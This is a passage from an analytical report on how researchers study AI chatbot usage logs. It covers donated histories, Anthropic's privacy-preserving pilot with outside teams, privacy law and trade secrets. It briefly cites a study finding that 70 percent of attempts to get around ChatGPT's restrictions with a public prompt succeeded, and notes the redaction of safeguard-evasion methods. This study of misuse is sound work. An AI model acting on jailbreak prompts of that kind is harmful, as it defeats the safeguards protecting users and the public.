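The Rutgers team found that health was the most common of 28 subjects, and the main subject of 10.2 percent of conversations. Health also ranked first in InVivoGPT, at 10.1 percent. The two groups recruited participants and classified conversations separately, so this is fairly good evidence that health is a leading use of ChatGPT among people willing to share their histories. The nearly identical percentages are probably a coincidence, because the share depends heavily on how health is defined. When the Rutgers team used a classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share rose to 22 percent.

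These sources are harder to check than WildChat. Karnam and colleagues published their code but do not share the donated conversations and will delete them within three years of the project's end. Rutgers University publishes only totals, as the providers do. The caution is reasonable because users told their chatbots about illnesses and family problems, but a second team can't confirm that the researchers classified the conversations correctly and would have to recruit its own participants.

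All these collections also cover consumer chat much better than other uses. People can donate their own account history, but employees usually can't donate their employer's records. A chat history also wouldn't show what happens when a company's software calls a model through an API.

### The AI Observatory

In 2026, researchers pooled several existing datasets to get a broader picture. The resulting AI Observatory contains 24,521 conversations (85,633 turns) that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the conversations came from seven datasets that earlier researchers had collected with users' consent. One of the seven is WildChat, according to Ready Thoughts' blog post *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know* (2026).

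Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre of MIT led the project. Longpre had also led the 2024 call for AI companies to protect good-faith testers. Reuel told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

The researchers labelled each conversation by the user's goal, its subject, and how later messages related to earlier ones. They also found that Anthropic's work-focused method would have filtered out about 48 percent of the pooled conversations.

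A method that matches conversations to occupations drops those that don't belong to any job. If one person asks Claude to find an error in an invoice and another asks how to tell their mother about a divorce, the invoice request matches a bookkeeper's task and is kept, while the question about the divorce is dropped. Donated histories contain many questions about health, religion, family and money, which suggests that such a filter could remove a lot of private use.

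The evidence doesn't support a claim as precise as "Anthropic's index misses half of what people do with Claude." A random sample of 24,521 conversations would put the 48 percent within about 1 percentage point of the true figure, or 1.5 points if each of the 5,000 users counted only once. But these conversations are not a random sample of AI use, and the result depends on how many came from each dataset.

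Suppose the filter would remove 70 percent of the conversations in a dataset full of fiction and 30 percent of those in a dataset from programmers. A pool with 45 percent fiction-heavy conversations and 55 percent programmers' conversations would give

0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 30 = 48 percent

The answer would be 62 percent if the fiction-heavy dataset supplied four fifths of the pool instead, and 38 percent if it supplied one fifth, even though people's use of AI would be the same in both cases.

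The differences between datasets are real and hard to remove. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from. The datasets included WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, though they may not be the same seven as the Observatory's. Suh and Chang gave the classifier only the users' messages, with obvious clues such as privacy tags removed. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing.

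One possible remedy is to adjust a pool so that each subject and type of request has the right weight. Suh and Chang tested something similar with the Observatory's categories, selecting conversations from pairs of datasets so that both had the same mix of purposes, subjects and follow-ups, and similar lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75 and 83 percent, when guessing would have given 50. So two datasets can match in the Observatory's categories and still contain noticeably different conversations.

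The 48 percent is also an average over 52 models, while Anthropic's index covers Claude. Claude's users do more technical work than ChatGPT's, so the filter might remove a smaller share of their conversations. Only Anthropic can calculate that share, though its later reports count personal use and coursework separately.

The broader point is better supported than the number. OpenAI's own data and the donations from four countries both suggest that work is a minority of ChatGPT use. A report that covers only work therefore misses much of what people do with chatbots, and would be a poor basis for deciding, for example, whether chatbots give safe medical advice. Longpre's conclusion that "No single company report tells the whole story" seems right, and it also applies to the Observatory.

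### Do logs and surveys agree about work?

Researchers can check providers' figures on AI use at work against a survey. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, and weighted the results to match the US population. Unlike a provider's log, a survey also includes people who don't use AI.

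The survey first asked for each worker's occupation, then showed the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O*NET. Workers selected the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used AI. For example, a lawyer might see "prepare legal documents" and "research legal information" and say she does both but uses AI only for the second.

Bick and colleagues grouped the answers into 332 tasks and calculated each task's share of all AI-assisted work. They correlated these shares with the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had published. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

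| Sources compared | Shares of 332 tasks | Rank order of the 332 tasks | Shares of 9 broad groups of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

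The survey and the providers' data agree moderately well on which tasks are more popular, even though the correlations in the first column are very weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that the survey explains about 1 percent of the variation in OpenAI's shares. The sources disagree most about the size of a few very large tasks, and a single task accounts for 50 to 64 percent of the squared difference between the survey and each provider.

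The largest task in OpenAI's data is "Edit written materials or documents", with 15.1 percent of use. In the survey its share is 0.1 percent, and only 2.4 percent of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Far more workers than that edit documents, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

Bick and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. If our lawyer pastes in a contract clause and asks for a shorter version, the classifier usually has no information that she is a lawyer, so it labels the request as text editing. The survey would count the same request as preparing legal documents, which is also a reasonable label.

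Deming is an author of both the OpenAI study and the survey. In Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), he described a similar pattern in the ChatGPT data. The top use among educators was "documenting/recording information" instead of teaching, and he concluded that people used ChatGPT in such a general way that it applied to every job. The survey paper suggests that classifiers may also produce such results by preferring general labels when they lack context.

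The classification problem isn't the only possible explanation. The number of chats that a task produces depends on three things:

chats about a task = task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

The survey measures how common a task is and what share of people use AI for it, but not how many chats it takes. Suppose that fixing a program and drafting a letter are equally common, and half of the people who do each use AI. If a program takes ten chats to fix and a letter takes one to draft, the log will correctly show ten times as many chats about programs, and the survey will correctly give the two tasks equal shares.

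The sources also cover different people and dates. The category "Design computer or information systems or applications" accounts for 16.7 percent of use in Anthropic's data but 0.5 percent in OpenAI's, perhaps partly because programmers like Claude. The Anthropic data came from a March 2025 release, several months before the first survey round. Both companies' studies left out employer accounts, while the survey covered AI use at work regardless of how people got access to it.

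The survey covered only ten tasks per worker, so it couldn't record a lawyer's editing unless editing was on her list. Workers may also forget how they use AI, or prefer not to admit it. The survey is therefore useful to compare with the logs, but it can't show that the logs are wrong.

Grouping the tasks more broadly helps to separate these explanations. With nine groups instead of 332 tasks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's data agree almost completely, at 0.94, which suggests that their disagreement is mostly about detailed labels. The survey's agreement with each of them rises only to a little under 0.6, so labels alone probably don't explain why it differs from them. Microsoft's data still differs from all the other sources. The cause may be a real difference in its users or product, or a difference in its method, and Bick and colleagues could not measure how much each mattered.

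The results do give researchers a good reason not to use chat logs to estimate which occupations use AI most. Several teams have used Anthropic's figures this way by matching chats to tasks and then tasks to occupations. If a classifier labels the lawyer's contract as editing, this method counts her AI use as an editor's.

A better test would compare workers' survey answers with their own chats. Bick's team had answers from one group of people and totals from others. Karnam and colleagues had both survey answers and complete chat histories from 300 participants, but the survey asked about general purposes, such as learning and entertainment, rather than work tasks. A panel that also recorded its members' occupations could run the test without a provider's help, at least for conversations on personal accounts.

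## What happened when outside researchers studied Claude's usage logs?

Donated chat histories cover only people who agree to share them. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams pose their own questions about samples of its consumer logs, with about 250,000 conversations per team, and write up their own results. Anthropic said in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (26 August 2026) that it believed these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT also had outside economists among its authors, but they worked with OpenAI staff.

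None of them ever read a Claude conversation. They received only grouped results from the tool behind Anthropic's Economic Index.

### How Anthropic Insights works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the tool that made this possible, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. For example, researchers might want to know which legal problems people bring to Claude. One user has asked how to recover a deposit from her landlord and typed in her name and the flat's address. The tool would process her conversation as follows.

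1. It draws a random sample of conversations, which happens to include hers.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some questions have fixed answers, such as a rating from 1 to 6. Others are open, such as "what task is the user working on?" Claude has instructions to omit private details, so its answer here might be "recover a rental deposit from a landlord".
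3. The tool converts each open answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups the answers whose numbers are close together. The deposit question ends up with other disputes between tenants and landlords.
4. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It can also merge small groups until they are large enough.
5. Claude looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. It then checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
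6. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts. They might learn that 1,900 conversations concerned tenancy disputes and that Claude rated 15 percent of those as high-stakes.

Researchers can also have Claude first answer yes or no to whether something went wrong in a conversation, and describe the problem only if it answers yes. Ordinary code counts simple things such as the number of messages.

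Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That is good evidence that Claude can sort conversations by topic. But the tests did not cover questions about a user's mood or how well Claude behaved, which are much harder to judge, and the pilot's teams asked many such questions.

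The tool also protects privacy differently from Facebook's URLs dataset, which used differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found such formal guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions, so they used several layers of protection and measured how much private information got through. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final groups.

### From contract to data

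In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside teams: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the teams had expertise that the company lacked, and the company already knew them and trusted them to cope with an unpolished pilot.

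Anthropic had a contractual right to review each team's work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people violate the company's usage policies, the company's confidential information, and research accuracy. The teams could otherwise publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic.

Accuracy is the easiest ground for requesting changes to abuse, since a company can call any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to how the write-ups described the tool's methods. Outsiders can't confirm this without the drafts, but the published Stanford paper includes results a company might have preferred to omit, such as the share of problems it attributes to Claude.

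Anthropic had broader review rights than in the pilot for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Consumer usage statistics are less commercially sensitive, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to give up control in the pilot.

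After the contracts were in place, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies Claude's effects on people, helped each partner write questions that the tool could handle. The partners then tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text and check whether Claude had answered their questions sensibly. They could revise the questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them.

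Anthropic ran all the queries on its own servers and paid for them. It gave the partners credits for their rehearsals when needed. Stanford's team also had a seed grant from its university.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | How people work with Claude | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
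| Groups redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus all the results of one question | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
| Full write-up by early December 2026 | Published | Unfinished | Unfinished |

All the conversations came from April and May 2026 and from users of Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise plans and API users. These exclusions matter most for METR's study, because many professional programmers presumably use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through an employer. METR's sample also included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train its models on their data.

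Anthropic staff read every description of an open-ended group before sharing it. Some groups consisted of people breaking Anthropic's rules. The company shared most of these and says it redacted only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, not of what they were trying to do. It told the partners which groups it had changed and why. It also passed grouped results about misuse to its Safeguards team, as it does in its internal studies.

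The Stanford paper describes the redactions differently, saying that Anthropic removed fewer than 5 percent of conversations because they did not comply with its usage policies. But the paper's main counts cover 249,834 of the 250,000 conversations, so the redactions probably affected the descriptions of some groups and left the overall counts almost intact. This would do little harm to a study of how people work with Claude, but a team studying how people evade safeguards would have lost the descriptions it needed most.

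The Societal Impacts team had the final say on what data to share. The partners then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. In August Anthropic published the exact outputs each partner had received, so other researchers can recalculate the percentages without applying for access.

### What did the Stanford team find?

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study, used conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Its 17 facets covered how much was at stake in people's tasks, how much control they kept, and where problems arose in their work with Claude.

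The team first tested its questions on WildChat. For each question, it labelled ten conversations by hand and compared its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The labels matched only 56 percent of the time. The team then rewrote the instructions to clarify the definitions wherever the labels differed, until the model agreed with the human labels on all ten conversations.

The final score of 100 percent is weak evidence, because the team had adjusted the instructions to fit those same ten conversations. Even ten new conversations would have been too few, because a model that is right 74 percent of the time would still label all ten correctly about once in twenty attempts (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

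A further test used 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the labels were spread:

evenness = H / log K

Here K is the number of possible labels and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the labels are. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The four scores in the paper are between 0.75 and 0.80. This test can expose a useless question, such as one that gives almost every conversation the same label, but it can't show that the labels are right, because labels assigned uniformly at random would also score close to 1.

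The team could not check any labels against real Claude conversations and expected some to be wrong. The large sample makes the percentages precise but does not correct for the model's consistent errors.

#### High-stakes work

The study's most prominent finding is about the stakes of the tasks. Claude sorted tasks by how hard they would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much damage a mistake could do. The last column of this table shows the shares recalculated to include the 34 percent of conversations that did not involve such a task.

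| Stakes | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | A presentation draft for colleagues | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |
| No task with clear stakes | Casual chat | – | 34% |

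Anthropic's summary of the study mistakenly says that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The figure is 56 percent of the conversations that had a task to assess, or about 37 percent of all conversations. The recalculation is supported by a separate yes-or-no question, which flagged 7.8 percent of all conversations as high-stakes.

"Consequential" is also a broad label if it includes a delicate email to a client. The high-stakes category is closer to what most readers would take the word to mean. It was most common in legal and financial guidance, where it made up about 24 percent of conversations.

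The Stanford team's result is compatible with earlier evidence that people prefer to give AI low-stakes work, although the team contrasts the two. A worker with 100 consequential tasks and 20 trivial ones might take 30 of the consequential tasks and 15 of the trivial ones to Claude. Two thirds of her conversations would then be consequential, even though she is much more willing to hand over trivial work. A usage log can't measure this preference because it doesn't include the tasks that people kept for themselves.

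#### Control, learning and friction

In 72 percent of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. In 18 percent, Claude did the work with little or no human input. That share was 59 percent for making presentation slides and 4 percent for fixing consumer hardware. The difference is plausible, since someone with a broken printer has to keep reporting what the printer does.

People also seemed more careful when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged was 21 percent for the former and 13 percent for the latter. But the log ends when the user leaves the chat, so researchers can't tell from it whether someone rewrote a contract afterwards or signed it without reading it.

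Claude taught the user something in 47 percent of all conversations, or 67 percent of those left after the team screened out the 30 percent in which the user was not trying to learn. Claude taught at similar rates across 19 countries, but users more often asked it to explain things in countries that an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights rates as better prepared for AI. The correlation was 0.54, which is suggestive but uncertain with so few countries.

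The team found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 percent of conversations. Claude attributed 42 percent of these cases to a combination of unclear requests and misunderstandings by the model, 39 percent to the model alone and 19 percent to the user alone. Users tried to fix the problem in 79 percent of the cases with friction. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, a better result or learning 81.5 percent of the time.

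These numbers depend heavily on how friction is defined and on Claude's judgement. A single clarifying question can count as friction. Anthropic also warns that Claude tends to report a problem when asked to look for one, so the true rate may be lower. Because the same tool judged whether the friction helped, the 81.5 percent does not measure how much users learned or how good their finished work was.

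### What have Oxford and METR found so far?

Oxford's and METR's results are available only as short summaries, which Anthropic (2026) described as early.

The Oxford lab studied how users' feelings correlated with Claude's behaviour. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They seemed more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric, and satisfied when it simply helped. The lab also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

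These patterns do not show that Claude's warmth makes people happier. A cheerful user may get a warmer reply, or an easy request may make both sides friendlier. Claude also rated both the user and the assistant from the same text. If it treats one polite exchange as evidence of a warm assistant and a happy user, the two ratings will rise together even if the user was only being polite. The full Oxford paper may address this, perhaps by comparing Claude's ratings with what users say they felt.

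To measure how much AI speeds up work, METR compares how long a task took with AI to Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without it. If the estimate is three hours and the user spent one, the work went three times as fast. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included the release of a new Claude model, which let METR compare usage before and after. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time.

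METR tested Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two correlated. This supports the comparison between models better than it supports any single speedup estimate. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the true times, but apparent speedups of 3 for the older model and 6 for the newer one would really be 1.5 and 3. The newer model's speedup would still be twice the older one's. Even that comparison could mislead if people gave the newer model different kinds of work.

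In February, METR had tried a similar analysis on Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR's researcher had to separate messages typed by people from those written by another AI agent, because only the typed messages indicated time a person had spent. The researcher checked the sorting by reading 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. METR could not do this check in the pilot, which had far more data but no readable transcripts.

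Anthropic's own economists were studying whether users without coding experience could direct Claude Code through complex work, a related question. They analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic put METR in touch with them and says that both projects improved. Sharing methods can prevent simple mistakes, but it also makes agreement between the two studies weaker evidence that their findings are correct, particularly if both rely on Claude's judgement.

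### The attempt to identify users

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify the people in it. The researchers received the groups due for publication, a document defining what counted as a privacy violation, and $1,000 in Claude credits.

Their task was to act as a "motivated intruder", the UK data protection regulator's term for a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. They would have succeeded by linking a named person to a conversation or inferring a sensitive fact about someone, such as an illness. Exposing an organisation's secret plans or a small group, such as a local religious congregation, would also have counted.

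The Imperial team could not do any of these things, but it found one pattern that Anthropic had not listed as a violation. When many people used the same software tool with Claude, the description of their group sometimes kept distinctive phrases from the tool. The researchers used such phrases to link one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project.

Anthropic did not redact the group because knowing that many people use a popular project reveals nothing about any one of them, which seems reasonable. A phrase from a company's internal software would be more worrying, though such software would rarely have enough unrelated users to form a group. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, make the descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the Imperial team's method on future data. A higher minimum will also hide rarer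 uses of Claude, which some researchers will want to study.

The test is useful evidence about the data Anthropic published. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit and its assumptions about attackers do not rule out leaks, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough. When they reported their concerns, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and described further protections it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content.

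### How independent were the studies?

Shortly before Anthropic published the pilot, AI researchers told Guo that companies "only release the data they want us to see". The pilot partly addresses this complaint. Outside researchers chose what to ask about ordinary use of Claude, and the samples did not depend on people volunteering their chat histories. The researchers did not need Anthropic to approve their conclusions before publishing. Anthropic said its partners had pursued research it would not have thought to design.

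Anthropic chose the three partners and already knew them all. Meta had drawn criticism for much the same thing in its 2020 election project. Working with familiar teams is sensible when a procedure is new and likely to go wrong, and METR has since criticised Anthropic's safety claims, so a relationship with the company does not guarantee favourable findings. Still, a researcher whom Anthropic distrusted could not join the pilot, and no outside body could overrule Anthropic's choice.

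The partners also had little chance to notice when Claude misinterpreted a question. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of asking Claude for every user's attitude to running. Claude might classify someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. The resulting group would have a confident description and a precise count, but both would be meaningless. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "not applicable", which the Stanford team did for many of its questions.

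Other errors come from how Claude writes the descriptions. Its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because Anthropic also uses the tool to find misuse. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these groups to measure how common a harm is. The advice is sound, but it also gives the company an easy way to discount any unflattering group. The same caution applies to flattering groups, since Claude could also overstate how often its users are satisfied or in control.

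Anthropic's own researchers also don't read the conversations when they use the tool for research, but they can revise a question many times over several weeks. The partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to finalize their questions on WildChat data, where people do more casual and creative writing than on Claude. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the model had misinterpreted the wording.

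The partners would have had a better trial run with a small set of real Claude conversations from users who had agreed to let researchers read them. They could have compared Claude's answers with the text before the full run, and measured the error rate on fresh examples afterwards. Anthropic says it is looking for better ways for outsiders to develop their questions in advance, but has not said what they will be.

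### Will the programme grow?

Anthropic called the pilot expensive to run and slow by the standards of an AI company. It took about six months from the first work with the partners to publication, and served only three teams.

Computing was probably a small part of the expense. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about $122 for 250,000. The pilot's runs would have cost more because they included more questions, but the main burden was likely the staff time spent revising questions, reviewing contracts and reading hundreds of descriptions. The Stanford study alone produced 891 groups. Anthropic could afford many more runs, but it would need more reviewers or a faster way to review the results.

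The company has published a form for researchers who want access and says it will expand slowly. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have announced any new partners.

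## Why are AI usage logs harder to share than platform data?

AI usage logs contain what people wrote, often at length and about other people as well as themselves. Facebook's URLs dataset was easier to protect, because the most private thing it could reveal was that someone had seen a link or responded to it. Anthropic's staff had to read hundreds of group descriptions before three outside teams could see them, even though the descriptions contained no conversations.

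Two reports from August 2024 proposed ways to open AI companies' records to researchers. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) suggested that users donate their chat histories and that companies publish statistics on how people use their products and give researchers direct access to logs. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), written with support from the Mozilla Foundation, made eight recommendations. Most concerned testing AI models, but one was for a researcher access programme with an independent mediator.

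### Private text without names

Chatbot conversations are normally private, and removing names and other identifiers before sharing a log often leaves enough detail to identify the user.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only vet on an island of 900 people. I spent three weeks in a clinic for my drinking in March, and my brother-in-law, who owns the other half of the practice, has just found out. Can he force me out?" The message contains no name, address or phone number, so a program that removes these would leave it unchanged. Anyone from the island who read it would know who wrote it and would learn about the clinic. A stranger could probably find the vet with a web search.

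A stricter program could change "vet" to "professional" and "an island of 900 people" to "a small community". The vet would be harder to identify, but a researcher studying whether people in remote places use chatbots instead of lawyers could no longer tell that the vet lives somewhere remote. The program would also have to make such decisions correctly in millions of conversations.

Nicholas hoped that secure environments and differential privacy could reduce the risk of direct access. A secure environment stops researchers from taking a copy of the vet's message, but they can still read it. Differential privacy adds noise to data, which works well for counts but is much harder to do to a sentence while keeping it useful. Nicholas conceded that technical protections might never be good enough to justify direct access.

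Grouped results, as in Anthropic's pilot, avoid the problem, but researchers can't check them against the text.

### What users agreed to

Most people who ask a chatbot about a divorce or a lump do not expect a university researcher to read the question, but these conversations are sometimes already less private than they think. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, created accounts on 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 and typed in prompts, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. Outside tracking companies received conversation titles from 21 of the sites and exact prompts from nine. Many chatbots write a title summarising each conversation and put it in the web page, where ordinary advertising and analytics scripts can read it.

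These leaks make it harder for a company whose website leaks data to cite privacy as its only reason for refusing researchers, though they don't justify sharing more data without users' knowledge.

The GDPR is more favourable to research than companies sometimes suggest. It lets an organisation use personal data it collected for another purpose in scientific research, as long as it takes precautions such as replacing names with codes. Researchers who receive the data need their own legal basis, such as users' consent or a legitimate interest that users' rights do not outweigh. They must normally tell the people concerned that they have the data, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

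Information about health, religion, politics or sexuality has extra protection. To study it, researchers usually need explicit consent or an EU or national law that permits the research. This is a bigger obstacle for chat logs than for most platform data, because people mention such information in conversations about other topics. For example, a user asking for a week of dinner recipes may mention that they have diabetes.

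The research provisions also only permit sharing, so a nervous provider can still refuse unless Article 40 applies.

In the US, the main law on the privacy of stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents without the consent of the sender or recipient. Companies may give other records, such as when a user sent a message, to private researchers, but the Act restricts giving them to government bodies, which might include state universities.

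Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and it is unclear how the law applies to them. If the provider counts as the recipient of a prompt, it may itself be able to consent to disclosure. If it only stores the user's messages, it probably needs the user's consent. Even a provider that is confident the Act allows disclosure has to keep its privacy promises, because the FTC can penalise companies that mislead users, as it did with Facebook.

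Data donation is attractive mainly because users' consent would resolve much of this uncertainty. Nicholas suggested that companies add a "Share your data with researchers" option to their products. Researchers could also collect donations through an API, a file that the user downloads, or a browser extension that copies what the user sees. But donated histories leave out people who won't share theirs, and donors can't consent for everyone they have written about, as the vet couldn't for her brother-in-law.

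### Confidential work and trade secrets

An accountant who pastes a client's unpublished results into a chatbot puts the client's secret in the provider's log. Programmers do the same with their employers' source code. Removing personal names does not protect this information, and the accountant has no right to release it.

Providers usually deal with confidential business material by leaving out business customers, as Anthropic did in its pilot. This protects the customers with the strictest contracts, but many people also use personal accounts at work, so confidential material remains in the data. Researchers also lose much of the professional use they would need to study, for example, how law firms rely on AI.

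Logs can also reveal information about the provider's business, including what customers use the product for and how often it fails them. Competitors could also train a model on the answers. Nicholas gives the example of Vicuna, which researchers at Berkeley made by training an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training it cost $300, and the researchers estimated that it performed about 90 percent as well as a leading chatbot. That estimate was generous, but a provider still has good reason not to let a rival download millions of its model's answers.

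A secure environment would largely prevent that kind of copying, but researchers could still publish something the provider considers secret. Providers therefore also want to review drafts, as Anthropic did in its pilot. A company could misuse this review, because it has an interest in calling bad news confidential. Under Article 40, an EU regulator decides whether a trade-secret objection is justified, but a voluntary programme has no independent party to decide this.

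A dispute over outside evaluators in October 2026 showed how hard it is to agree on these rights. Evaluators assess the risks of AI models, sometimes from inside the company, and generally don't study how customers use them, but the companies' worries apply to both kinds of research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence".

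The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators on their premises would take information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

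Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

The fear of leaks to rivals is reasonable, but a ban on working for two companies at once addresses it more directly than giving a company control over the report. Secrets in the report itself are harder to handle. Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk. If readers see a note that OpenAI has made large cuts, they know something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the conclusion.

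Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, one of the three teams in the Claude pilot, was starting to get "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make all the relevant information public because some was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Giving a few outsiders deep access is a sensible response to that problem, but the public then has to trust evaluators whom the company chose.

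### Records of misuse

In some of the conversations in a usage log, people try to do harm, and some of those people succeed. Researchers need these records to learn how well a model's safeguards work. For example, Nicholas notes that the WildChat researchers studied attempts to get around ChatGPT's restrictions using a prompt that was already public, and found that 70 percent succeeded. But publishing a log that contains a method that is not yet public would teach that method to others.

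The usual remedy is to publish how often something happened but not how it was done, as Anthropic did in its pilot. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has withheld a dangerous method or an embarrassing failure.

A company could instead share the full records with a few vetted researchers, but those records might include sexual images of children, which AI systems can produce. Nicholas warns that researchers who received such images could face serious legal liability. The company's permission would not protect them from criminal law.

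The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 covers a different risk, that a company will sue or suspend researchers who test its systems in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies could suspend researchers for such testing and that few had a sufficient appeals process, so the worry was justified. The safe harbour would help researchers create their own records of how a model responds to harmful requests, but they still could not tell how common those requests are, because they would have no record of what other users ask.

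To make usage data available, Nicholas proposed legal protection for researchers who build tools, such as browser extensions, that copy a user's conversations with the user's permission but without the company's. NYU's Ad Observatory could have used such protection when Facebook disabled its researchers' accounts.

### Logs of what agents do

Nicholas wrote mainly about chat. By late 2026, AI systems also worked as agents that used software and carried out long tasks, so their logs recorded what they did and any information they found.

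The owner of a small firm might ask an AI agent to find out why three customers haven't paid. The agent searches her mailbox, opens 60 messages, checks the firm's accounts and sends three reminders. In one message it opened, a customer explains that he has lost his job and is having chemotherapy. His message is now in the AI provider's log, although he has never used the provider's product and may not know that the firm does.

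The owner can agree to share her instructions, but she can't agree on the customer's behalf. Asking everyone whose information an agent has read would be impractical. The provider could instead share a list of actions without their contents, such as "searched mailbox" and "sent message". Researchers could use it to study how often agents send email or how long their tasks take. But a polite reminder to the right customer would look the same as a threat to the wrong one, so the list would be of little use for studying mistakes.

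The provider's log may not show the consequences of an agent's actions either. For example, it may record that the agent sent a reminder but miss the complaint that arrives a week later, when the agent no longer has the mailbox open.

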